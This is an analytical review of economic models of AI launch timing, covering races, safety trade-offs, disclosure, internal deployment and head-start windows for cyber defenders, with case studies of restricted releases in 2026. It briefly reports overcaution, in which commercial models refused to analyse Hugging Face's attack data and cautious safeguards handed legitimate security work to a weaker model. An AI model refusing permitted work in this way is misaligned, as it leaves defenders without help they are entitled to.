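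When Tan lets each player believe that its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger disaster makes launching first more attractive. Suppose a player puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 25%. With D at 1,000, leading is worth −130 and following −250, so the advantage of leading grows from 70 to 120. With D at 10,000, it grows to 570. Tan calls the increase over 70 the saviour premium. Even with D at 1,000, the player would launch first if AGI were worth nothing, to keep its rival from launching. Both players may reason this way, although at most one can be right that its system is safer. A player that believed its rival's system was safer would have a reason to let the rival go first.

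Tan also presents the model as an option game, like Weeds's patent model, and lets the value of AGI fluctuate. But the thresholds come from comparing L with F, and L with zero, at a single date. They omit the value of waiting for more information, which Tan leaves to later work. The model therefore doesn't show that fear of a rival destroys the option to wait when a disaster would be shared.

The cancellation result applies if a rival would launch anyway, at the same risk, if the developer held back. This is plausible when several developers have nearly identical finished models and at least one of them doubts the danger. It is less plausible when the only two capable developers both consider a launch too risky and each can see what the other is doing.

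### Danger from a launch and danger from development

These models place the danger at different stages, which affects what each can tell an analyst about a launch date.

| Model | What each developer chooses | When the danger arises |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | When to use the technology, and which version | At use |
| Tan | When to launch AGI | At launch |
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up for speed | When the winner completes its AI |
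| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | When a firm reaches AGI |
| Gan | Share of computing power spent on research | While models become more capable, and while they are in use |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop developing | During development |

Only the first two are about launching. Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again, also concerns development. For an ordinary launch of a finished AI system, the models by Armstrong and by Bueno de Mesquita and their colleagues mainly help explain how safe the system is likely to be. They don't predict whether its developer will release it in March or in June.

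Moving the danger from development to use can reverse a result. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, both firms are at level 10 and the discount rate is 5% a month. Suppose the hazard of 0.01t now lasts for as long as the more advanced product remains on sale. One more month of development still raises a firm's profit by about 10%, but it also permanently raises the hazard from 10% to 11% a month. With discounting included, future profits then lose value at 16% a month instead of 15%, which reduces their total worth by about 6%.

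The firm gains from continuing, whereas in the original example it would stop. Its product is already so dangerous that a disaster will probably come soon anyway, so the firm loses less from a little more danger than it gains from the extra customers. Stopping would not persuade the rival to stop, because the rival faces the same trade-off. The upper bound of 10 therefore no longer holds when the danger comes from products in use.

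## What developers can see of each other

Most of the models so far assume that a developer sees at once when its rival launches or stops. Real developers see launches, but they often have to guess how far along a rival is, what its safety tests found and whether it has stopped work. Sharing each kind of information has a different effect. Visible progress tends to speed up a close race. Shared test results can prevent unsafe launches, unless developers respond by launching sooner. News that a rival has stopped makes it easier for a developer to stop too, but when that news travels slowly, speeding it up only slightly can make the outcome worse.

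### Progress that rivals cannot see

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose products improve in random jumps. Each firm sees only its own progress. Either can end the race at any time by launching (in the paper's main application, by patenting), and the other firm then gets less.

A firm learns only that its rival hasn't launched yet. Each firm launches once the value of its product passes a threshold, and this threshold falls over time. Early on, a rival is unlikely to have anything worth launching, so the firm has little reason to hurry. Later, a rival that still hasn't launched has probably made several improvements and may need only one more before it does.

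Suppose a product's value starts at 0.1 and an improvement arrives every five months on average. Each improvement adds an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 1. The discount rate is 5% a month, and the firm that launches second gets nothing. A lone firm would launch once the value reached 4. With a rival working in secret, the launch threshold starts at about 3.55 and falls towards 0.8.

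If the firms could see each other's progress, one would launch by the time the two products were together worth 1.6. Reaching that point takes at most six months on average, whereas a lone firm would take about 24 months to launch. Secrecy weakens the usual undercutting because neither firm knows whether it needs to hurry. Even so, the firms launch earlier than they would under a joint plan, at least when one firm's progress does not affect what the other earns by launching second.

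A bigger prize for the first firm does not always bring the launch forward. If research costs each firm 0.05 a month, the threshold eventually falls to 0.6. With double the prize, it falls only to 0.7, because further improvements are worth more relative to the cost of research.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models a developer that does not know whether it has a rival. Each of two researchers has a breakthrough at a random, secret time and then decides how long to improve the idea before disclosing it, and whoever discloses second gets nothing.

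Let b be the monthly rate at which a rival has its breakthrough. If b is constant, it acts like an addition to the discount rate. With the quality curve from the benchmark example, a developer improves its model for

(1/γ) ln((γ + r + b)/(r + b)) months.

With γ = 0.2 and r = 0.05, this gives:

| Rival's breakthrough rate b, per month | Months spent improving the model | Quality at launch |
|---|---|---|
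| 0 | 8.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 4.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 2.9 | 0.44 |

Fear of an unseen rival therefore lowers quality, but a visible rival at the same stage would lower it more. When the winner takes everything, two equal developers that can see each other launch immediately, when their products are worth almost nothing. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) likewise found that private information tends to preserve some of the profit that a race would otherwise use up.

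Faster research can raise or lower quality. If breakthroughs become more frequent, developers spend less time on each idea, which lowers quality. If research tools help them improve an idea faster, quality can rise even though they launch sooner. With b at 0.10, doubling the rate of improvement, γ, to 0.4 shortens the work from 4.2 to 3.2 months but raises quality from 0.57 to 0.73.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

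Armstrong and colleagues modeled teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). They found that teams with more information could take more safety risks.

When everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead determines how safe it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by G and chooses safety level S. To overtake it, the second team must set its own safety below S − G, and winning at that level is worth S − G to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − enmity) × S. The second team therefore holds back only if

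S ≤ G / enmity.

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 can maintain full safety, but one ahead by 0.1 can maintain only 20%.

If each of two teams knows only its own capability, its safety level is that capability divided by (1 + enmity), up to a maximum of 1. The model then gives these probabilities of disaster, where μ is the highest possible capability:

| μ | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
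|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Risk is lowest in every row when developers know nothing about any model, even their own. But real developers know a good deal about their own models, so the last two columns are a better guide to the effects of a rule that makes developers reveal their capabilities. Such a rule lowers the risk in the second row and raises it in the last two rows.

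When μ is 1, a team can make up for almost any gap in capability by cutting corners, so even a strong team has to worry about a rival whose capability it can't see. A team with a clear lead worries less when capabilities are public. When μ is 4, a strong team is already fairly sure it is ahead, and publicity mostly alerts it when its rival is close.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later examined what rivals should know. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which draws on their research, is more favourable to openness, concluding that making capabilities public reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. The model by Armstrong and colleagues comes close to that exception when enmity is high, because the highest score always wins, so a team that knows its rival's score can work out exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

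An average effect can also differ from the effect on the developer that is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants took more risks when they were behind. They did not know how long they had to catch up, because the race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Telling a developer that it is behind could therefore make it less careful, even if the same news reassures the leader.

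### Sharing test results

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) shows that competition can eliminate the whole benefit of sharing information about safety, even though such information seems easier to share because a warning about a common flaw could protect everyone.

In one model, firms consider the same risky project. Suppose two developers build on a shared technology that has a 50% chance of being safe, and that launching costs 0.6. The first to launch earns 1 if the technology is safe and nothing if it is not, and the other developer gets nothing. While they wait, each runs its own tests. If the technology has a flaw, each developer's tests find it at a rate of 20% a month, and a developer that finds it drops out.

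If developers hide their failures, a developer can't tell whether a rival that hasn't launched is still waiting or has found a flaw and given up. A developer that gets to launch first tests for longer because of the second possibility, which economists call the winner's curse. With these numbers, nobody launches before month 2.0, and launches that do occur come in month 3.4 on average.

If developers announce every failure immediately, each can learn from its rival's tests as well as its own, because a rival's silence is evidence that the technology is safe. Both then try to launch in month 1.0. The chance that they launch an unsafe technology is 67% whether or not they announce failures this way, because competition makes them launch as soon as they are 60% confident that the technology is safe, which is when a launch breaks even.

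Sharing results would make unsafe launches less likely if it did not also change the launch date. Suppose both developers have to wait until month 3. If the technology is unsafe, the chance that at least one of them launches it is 80% when they keep their results secret and 30% when they share them.

When developers choose their own launch dates, whether sharing is better than secrecy depends on how much harm a launch could do. At 60% confidence that a launch is safe, it benefits society on average if the harm from an unsafe launch is less than 1.5 times the benefit from a safe one. Sharing is then better because it brings the launch forward. If the harm is greater, secrecy is better because it delays a launch that would do net harm on average.

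As Choi and colleagues point out, this race is an extreme case of their own model, with perfectly correlated risks and winner-take-all payoffs. Sharing does better in their free-riding example, where p = 0.27, β = 0.85 and s = 0.70. One firm launches in period 1 while the other watches, so the chance of a catastrophe is 27%.

Suppose the two firms share their test results before deciding whether to launch in period 2. If their tests err independently, both tests will miss a flaw only 2.25% of the time. Waiting together is then worth 0.70 to each firm instead of 0.355, while launching alone is still worth 0.402. Neither firm has a reason to launch early, whatever its rival does, and the chance of a catastrophe falls to 0.6%.

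Sharing works here because testing takes the whole of period 1, so a firm cannot use the extra information to launch a few days sooner. A larger first-mover advantage weakens the result. At s = 0.90, waiting together becomes an equilibrium, but so does launching together in period 1. Sharing also helps less when the two models have less in common.

Drug companies seem to learn from each other's failures. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a study by Krieger, which found that a company was more likely to abandon a project after a rival using similar technology dropped out, even though the risk of being beaten had fallen.

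A rule that makes all developers disclose more can reduce their combined profit if they disclose at different rates. The more secretive developer learns faster because it sees its own failures and many of its rival's, and it can keep testing until the rival becomes confident enough to launch. If both disclose more, the rival gains confidence sooner and the secretive developer has less time to test.

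Suppose one developer discloses 20 percentage points more of its failures than the other. If coming second with a safe technology is worth less than 0.1, their combined profit always falls when both disclose more. If it is worth more than 0.22, their combined profit always rises. At 0.15, combined profit is highest when they disclose 33% and 53% of their failures. These figures exclude harm to anyone else.

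Disclosure also has to be verifiable. If a developer could claim without proof that a shared technology had failed, it would always do so to discourage its rival, and the rival would learn nothing from the claim.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In the second half of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and still faces the danger the rival creates.

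In the paper's main example, each of two firms would already stop if the other did. A year of development multiplies a firm's profit by e^0.5 and its rival's by e^(−0.25). The hazard rate of a disaster is 1 a year while either firm continues, and the discount rate is 10% a year. (The paper does not specify a unit of time, so years are used here for illustration.) Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, and racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never finds out.

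If detection is slow enough, racing forever sustains itself because neither firm expects its rival to notice a stop in time. This requires an average lag of more than

(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years.

The threshold lag is so long because stopping together is worth much more than racing. It falls to 2.3 years with a hazard rate of 0.6 and a discount rate of 30%. Even when the lag exceeds the threshold, the firms may still manage to stop together rather than race forever.

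With faster detection, the firms enter a war of attrition over who stops first. At an average lag of one month, a firm's payoff is 9.06 if it stops first and 9.60 if it continues until it learns that its rival has stopped. But if both firms hold out for another month, each loses about 0.6, so neither has much reason to hold out for long. Once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

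Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that some firms would never stop, whatever their rivals did. Trust is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. With an average lag of two years, the example has three zones:

- If trust is below 8.7%, no firm ever stops.
- If it is between 8.7% and 17.4%, two willing firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever because neither will stop first.
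- If it is above 17.4%, a firm gains by stopping first when its rival would otherwise race until it saw a stop. The chance that two willing firms race forever is then limited. It is at most 24% when trust is 30%, and at most 4% when trust is 50%.

These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is extreme. With a hazard rate of 0.6, no firm ever stops if trust is below about 38%.

Faster detection can lead to worse outcomes because it makes checking easier. The next table shows a firm's expected payoffs when trust is 8.3%.

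| Average lag | Stop together on an agreed date | Continue until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first and wait for the rival to notice | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If a firm needs 40 months to confirm that its rival has stopped, waiting for confirmation leaves it in danger for too long, so it does better to stop on the agreed date. If confirmation takes 12 months, waiting is better. Both firms would then wait for each other, so the joint stop fails, and stopping first is still worse than racing. If confirmation takes six months, a willing rival responds quickly enough to make stopping first slightly better than racing.

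In this example, the joint stop fails once the average lag is shorter than about 28 months, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag is below about seven months. Even below seven months, the chance that two willing firms race forever could be as high as 90% at a six-month lag and 38% at a one-month lag. At this level of trust, a small improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement.

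### Choosing what to disclose

To decide which disclosure would help in a particular race, an analyst can work through these steps:

1. Establish what the developers already know. Disclosure changes a launch date only if it changes what a developer believes about its rival.
2. Estimate the gap between them. Proof of a long lead would delay the launch, because the leader would have less reason to rush. If the developers are close, keeping progress private is usually safer. Check also whether the one behind would respond by cutting corners.
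3. For test results, ask whether the models are likely to share flaws and whether the developers could bring their launches forward. Sharing is most useful when flaws are common and something else, such as a fixed testing period, holds the dates in place.
4. For a plan to stop, find out whether the developers would stop on an agreed date or one after the other. Then compare the detection lag and the level of trust with the thresholds for that kind of stop.
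5. Check what else a disclosure would reveal. A detailed test report may also show how capable a model is, which could start a rush that outweighs the benefit of the safety information.

An early announcement is a voluntary disclosure of progress, so it belongs under the second step. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons economists have given for such announcements, including showing strength or commitment and persuading cautious competitors to leave. In its own model, where firms do not know how hard the problem is, a firm may share a partial success only if it comes soon after the race begins. An announcement can discourage a distant rival but may provoke a close one. Rivals also have reason to doubt claims they cannot check.

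A leak may be more believable because the developer did not choose to release it. Suppose a developer faces an unseen rival with b at 0.05 and plans to improve its model for 5.5 months. If a leak in month 3 reveals a rival at the same stage, and the winner takes everything, both will launch immediately with a quality of 0.45 instead of 0.67.

The prospect of leaks can also affect firms' decisions before any leak occurs. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that firms become more willing to patent minor results when their research is more likely to leak. A leaked test failure can instead stop a rival whose system has the same flaw from launching.

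## Launching to selected users first, or keeping the model internal

A developer can keep a finished model for its own staff, or give it to selected outside users before the public. Both choices postpone most of the income from a launch, so the developer needs another reason to make them. Internal use can speed up the developer's research out of rivals' sight. A selective launch can give people who defend computer systems time to prepare before attackers get the same tool.

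### What internal use is worth

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that AI developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a company may eventually be able to earn much more by using such a system itself than by selling access to it.

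AI researchers disagree about whether companies will launch models capable of AI research. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep these models internal, and 20% expected a public launch. Those who doubted that secrecy would last pointed to the pressure to earn money, leaks by insiders and a habit of boasting about capabilities. One participant expected companies to keep the strongest model and sell cheaper ones trained on its outputs. Training a model on another's outputs is called distillation, and rivals could do it too if they had access to the strongest model.

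A developer can launch a model and still use it internally to speed up research, so the case for delay depends on how much of that benefit a launch would take away. Rivals could distil the model and would learn what is possible, and customers would use computing power that could have gone into research. By waiting, the developer gives up income, user data and the other advantages of being first in the market.

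### When an innovator should stay silent

Firms that are deciding when to patent an invention face a similar trade-off. In the model by Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, each firm improves its invention in secret after a breakthrough, as in *Researcher's Dilemma*, with smaller gains each month. A patent ends the race and reveals the technology. A firm should patent when one more month of secrecy adds only as much value as it costs:

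monthly gain in value = r × value + monthly research cost + h × loss if a rival is first,

where h is the rate at which rivals patent.

Leaving out research costs gives a simple test for an AI developer. It should keep a model internal as long as secrecy raises the value of the eventual launch, each month, by more than

r + h × fraction of the value lost if a rival launches first.

Suppose r = 5% a month and a rival launches at a rate of 10% a month. If the leader's share s is 0.60, a developer whose rival launches first gets 40% of the market instead of 60%, a loss of one third. Secrecy then has to add at least 8.3% a month. At s = 0.90 it has to add at least 13.9%, and at s = 0.50 only 5%, because launching second doesn't reduce the developer's market share.

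Only gains that depend on secrecy count in favor of keeping a model internal. Suppose internal research raises the value of the eventual launch by 12% a month, but the developer would make 7 percentage points of that gain even after launching. Secrecy adds only 5% a month, so the developer should launch if s is 0.60. An analyst who used the full 12% would wrongly predict that it keeps the model internal.

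A developer already selling a popular model has less to gain from launching a better one, because some of the new sales would replace sales of the old model. Hopenhayn and Squintani give the example of Kodak, which was slow to sell digital cameras that would compete with its film business.

Hopenhayn and Squintani found that firms can disclose earlier or later than is best for society. Fear that a rival will be first makes them hurry, but each firm also ignores the research costs its rivals pay while the race continues, which makes it wait too long. When they calibrated their model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, firms disclosed too early, and the best research period for society was 43% longer than the one firms chose. They expect early disclosure where research is cheap and breakthroughs are frequent, and late disclosure where research is expensive and usually fails. Frontier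 AI research is expensive but moves fast, so their result doesn't show which error is more likely.

The comparison with patents is imperfect. A patent legally protects its owner, while a developer that launches a model has to rely on its head start, so secrecy is more attractive in AI. But launching a hosted model reveals less than a patent would, because customers see what the model can do but not how it works.

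A closer parallel is a 1996 model by Matutes and colleagues, which Hopenhayn and Squintani describe. A firm has finished some basic research and must decide when to disclose it. Secrecy gives the firm a lead in developing applications, but keeps it from selling the ones it already has. An AI developer faces nearly the same problem if the strong AI model corresponds to the basic research and its successors to the applications.

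No published model of AI launches yet includes a developer that chooses how long to keep a system internal, uses it in the meantime to build the next one, and risks losing the market to a rival. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) by Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, a developer may decline to release its system, but does so only when every kind of release would lose money, because an unreleased system earns nothing. Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities before deployment, which makes cooperation harder, but they fix the length of the delay. Without a model that combines these features, a forecast that developers will stop launching their best systems depends on a guess about how much a developer gains from each month of secrecy.

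### A head start for defenders

Landolt and colleagues also leave out internal research. In their game, the lab moves first and commits to a window of W weeks in which defenders have its new model and attackers do not. If W = 0, the lab launches to everyone at once. It can also impose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides.

The two sides then compete over a few software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The attacker can also work backwards from a shipped patch to the flaw it repairs. Each side makes one attempt a week, and the chance of success depends on which AI model it uses.

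Users remain exposed after a patch ships until they install it. Landolt and colleagues assume that another 11% are protected each week, so full protection takes nine weeks. Until then, an attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, causing damage proportional to the share of users still exposed.

The attacker has fewer steps to complete, so giving both sides a better model can help the attacker more. A step that succeeds with probability κ (kappa) each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. For the change from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its stronger successor, Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated probabilities give these average times for a single flaw:

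| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

A launch to everyone makes both sides faster but widens the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. A launch to the defender alone puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead. (These averages leave out the attacker's second route, through the patch.)

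Landolt and colleagues find the best window by solving the contest backwards from the last week, which gives the expected damage for each W. The defender's welfare is the negative of that damage, minus a small penalty for each action. From this they subtract a delay penalty of 0.05 for each week the lab withholds the model from attackers, on a scale where 1 is the damage from one week's attack on an unpatched flaw. The lab chooses the W with the highest total.

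With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public launch, it raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, and subtracting 1.2 for the delay leaves a net gain of 2.28. The frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27. Keeping attackers a generation behind for all 48 weeks would raise welfare by 3.75, but the deduction for delay would double to 2.4. The net gain would be only 1.35 because the second 24 weeks add little protection.

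The case for giving defenders some head start is much stronger than the case for giving them 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues ran 150 trials for each of four successive model launches, varying the success probabilities at random. Launching to defenders first was best in 80% to 95% of trials. But those trials had one flaw instead of two, and their median window for Mythos Preview was only 12 weeks.

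The best window length also depends on the loss from delay, which nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues set this loss within the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. They also assume that the lab counts the defender's welfare in full. A lab that gave it half the weight would act as if the loss from delay were twice as large, so it would choose a window of the same length or shorter.

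The success probabilities are uncertain too. Five simulated security experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated them from benchmark results and other documents. Because the experts run on the same AI model, they may share its mistakes, and the random trials would not reveal that. For a study of competing launches, however, the main gap is that the analysis includes only one lab, so attackers can't get a similar model from anyone else. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to later work.

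### When attackers have another source

Commey adds this possibility. Attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate λ (lambda), which adds up every route open to them, including their own development, theft, leaks, distillation and other developers' launches. Selected defenders put protection in place at a rate μ (mu). The head start is useful only if they do so before attackers find a substitute and before the window τ (tau) closes. The chance of that is

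μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish first if the window never closes. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before it does. With rates per month:

| Window | μ = 0.1, λ = 0.3 | μ = 0.2, λ = 0.3 | μ = 0.1, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17% | 31% | 23% |
| 6 months | 23% | 38% | 35% |
| Endless | 25% | 40% | 50% |

In the first column, even an endless window succeeds only one time in four. Doubling a three-month window raises the chance of success from 17% to 23%, while doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 31%. A lab in this position would do more good by helping its partners install patches than by making the public wait longer. The rates in the table are illustrative, as are those in Commey's own baseline, which assumes faster defenders and slower attackers and gives a three-month window a 42% chance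 of success.

A rival's launch shortens the useful window because attackers can then use the rival's model, whatever the first lab does. The prospect of a launch also makes later weeks of the window worth less when the lab makes its plan. For example, if a rival is likely to launch a comparable model soon, and this raises λ from 0.1 to 0.3 a month, each later week is less likely to arrive before attackers have a substitute.

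For example, let a successful head start be worth 30 times the cost of a month's delay. The lab should end the window when another month would add only as much expected protection as it costs, which is after

ln(30μ)/(μ + λ) months.

With μ = 0.1, the window is 5.5 months without the rival and 2.7 months with it. The rival may also increase the first lab's losses from delay by winning customers while the lab waits. If the loss per month doubles, the window falls to one month. A rival that restricts its own launch or adds effective safeguards has a smaller effect because it adds less to λ.

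Commey cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that roughly indicate how soon substitutes arrive. In July 2026, the best models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models launched four to seven months earlier. Landolt and colleagues' 24-week window, about five and a half months, would therefore end around the time attackers could download a similar model. However, the lag doesn't measure λ, because some attackers could steal a model sooner and others would lack the hardware to run a downloaded one.

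Restricting access also delays defenders whom the lab did not select. At Commey's baseline rates, attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and ordinary defenders have a 50% chance. An open release would therefore increase defenders' access more than attackers', if the model is equally useful to both. But it would also reach casual attackers who would never have found a substitute, so this comparison doesn't settle whether to release the model.

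Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 44% of them, and a window for defenders was best in 31%. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities that either policy is right.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and said it did not plan a general launch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a restricted programme that gave access to a group of large companies, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay. Publishing the results revealed what was possible, but Anthropic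 still controlled who could use the model.

OpenAI responded a week later with its own restricted release, giving selected users GPT-5.4-Cyber, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) reported. OpenAI had trained this version of an existing model to be more permissive about security work. The access programme had begun in February (Willison, 2026), so it was not purely a reaction to Anthropic.

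By 7 May, tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic's lead in this capability had therefore nearly gone within a month, but OpenAI was opening a version with fewer guardrails only to vetted defenders.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants. It predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that a general launch of such capabilities needed very strong safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

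One week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying system as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the vetted users with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed distillation attempts and risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This protects Anthropic against rivals as well as misuse. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models.

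Anthropic does not seem to have lost its technical lead during the nine weeks of restriction. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reported that Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in Anthropic's own tests. The amount of income Anthropic lost by waiting is unknown. It later suspended and then restored access to both new models, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

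The 63 days between the April announcement and the June launch aren't directly comparable to the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues recommend, because partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. More importantly, if the safeguards worked, the defenders' head start continued after the June launch, because attackers still couldn't use the model's full abilities. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same split, with Fable 5.1 on general sale and Mythos 5.1 still limited to vetted partners.

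The case therefore has two windows, one for ordinary customers and one for people who want the unguarded model, whereas Landolt and colleagues model only one. Having two windows makes a long head start less costly, because the developer earns money from the guarded version while access to the unguarded one is restricted. In the earlier example with the rival, halving the cost of delay would lengthen the best window from 2.7 to 4.5 months.

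Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Anthropic told Axios that it had made them deliberately cautious, so Fable 5 would hand some legitimate security work to the weaker model. Commey describes an example from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. Commercial models from unnamed providers refused to analyse the attack data, and Hugging Face's staff finished the analysis with a downloadable model on their own computers.

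Better safeguards and pressure from OpenAI would each explain why Anthropic launched in June, so the dates alone can't show the reason. The original restriction isn't clear evidence of caution either, because, as Commey points out, controlled access can protect a lab's income and its data about users even when it makes nobody safer.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. Landolt and colleagues likewise found that the speed of writing and testing patches affected the defender's welfare more than the speed of finding flaws did. To judge whether the head start worked, we would need to know what share of those flaws users had patched before attackers had a comparable model.

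## Comparing the models with actual launches

Most AI launches are as hard to interpret from outside as Anthropic's launch of Fable 5. Launch dates are public, but the models differ mainly over details that developers keep private, such as the date they had planned before a rival's news and the tests they skipped. Economists have better data on scientists, film distributors and hospitals, and some have run timing games in the laboratory.

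### What each model predicts

Suppose a developer plans to launch in June and hears in April that a rival is nearly ready. In a preemption game, it brings its launch forward. In a war of attrition, it waits, because the rival may soon go first. If it fixed its date long ago, it still launches in June. The models also differ in what they predict once the rival has launched.

| Model | If a rival is nearly ready | After a rival has launched | Testing before launch |
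|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption between two developers | Launch sooner | Take the time to finish, often months | The leader cuts it short, the follower does not |
| Preemption among three or more | Launch sooner | The first two may launch together | Early launchers cut it short |
| Dates fixed in advance | No change | No change | As planned |
| Joint waiting | Prepare to reply | Reply at once | Complete, with time to spare |
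| War of attrition | Wait | Launch after copying the leader | Complete, with time to spare |
| Watching for safety problems | Wait | Launch if no harm appears | The follower completes its tests |
| Chance or a common cause | No change | No change | Unrelated to rivals |

Several of the games in these rows can produce a cluster of launches, so changes of plan are more informative than the clustering itself. To identify the game, an analyst would want to know when each AI model was ready, when its developer planned to launch it and which tests the developer had scheduled, both before and after each piece of news about a rival.

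### From November 2025 to July 2026

Qi calls November 2025 the most striking confirmation of his forecast that rivals launch together, counting four leading models in six days. But OpenAI announced one of them, GPT‑5.1, on 12 November (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.1*, 2025), and Qi himself dates the last to 24 November, so the four launches spanned at least 12 days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 | xAI begins trying out early versions of Grok 4.1 on some users |
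| 12 November | OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-5.1 |
| 17 November | xAI opens Grok 4.1 to all users |
| 18 November | Google launches Gemini 3 Pro |
| 19 November | xAI offers Grok 4.1 to software developers |
| 24 November | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5 |

Grok 4.1 has three possible launch dates. xAI (2025) describes a two-week "silent rollout" to a growing share of its users. TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok 4.1 across Grok and X apps* (2025) gives 17 November for the public launch, and VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* (2025) gives 19 November for access through xAI's programming interface. The four launches span 12 days if Grok 4.1 is dated from its public launch, or 23 days if it is dated from the start of the silent rollout.

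xAI was already trying out Grok 4.1 on real users before any of the others launched, so it did not build the model in response to them. It could still have chosen 17 November with Google's plans in mind. Similarly, the six days between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave Anthropic time to change a date but not to develop a model. Strategy can therefore account for days or weeks of this timing, whereas preemption in Qi's model removes months of development. A shift of a week or two costs a developer very little, because the benchmark curve is nearly flat around its peak.

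Qi's earlier examples fit his forecast even less well. He lists GPT-4 (March 2023), Gemini (December 2023) and Claude 3 (March 2024) as early evidence of clustering, but these launches are spread over a year. They look more like the staggered launches his formula implies.

In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared an internal "code red". According to Qi, he did so because Gemini 3 had overtaken ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and OpenAI moved resources from planned products to its response. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

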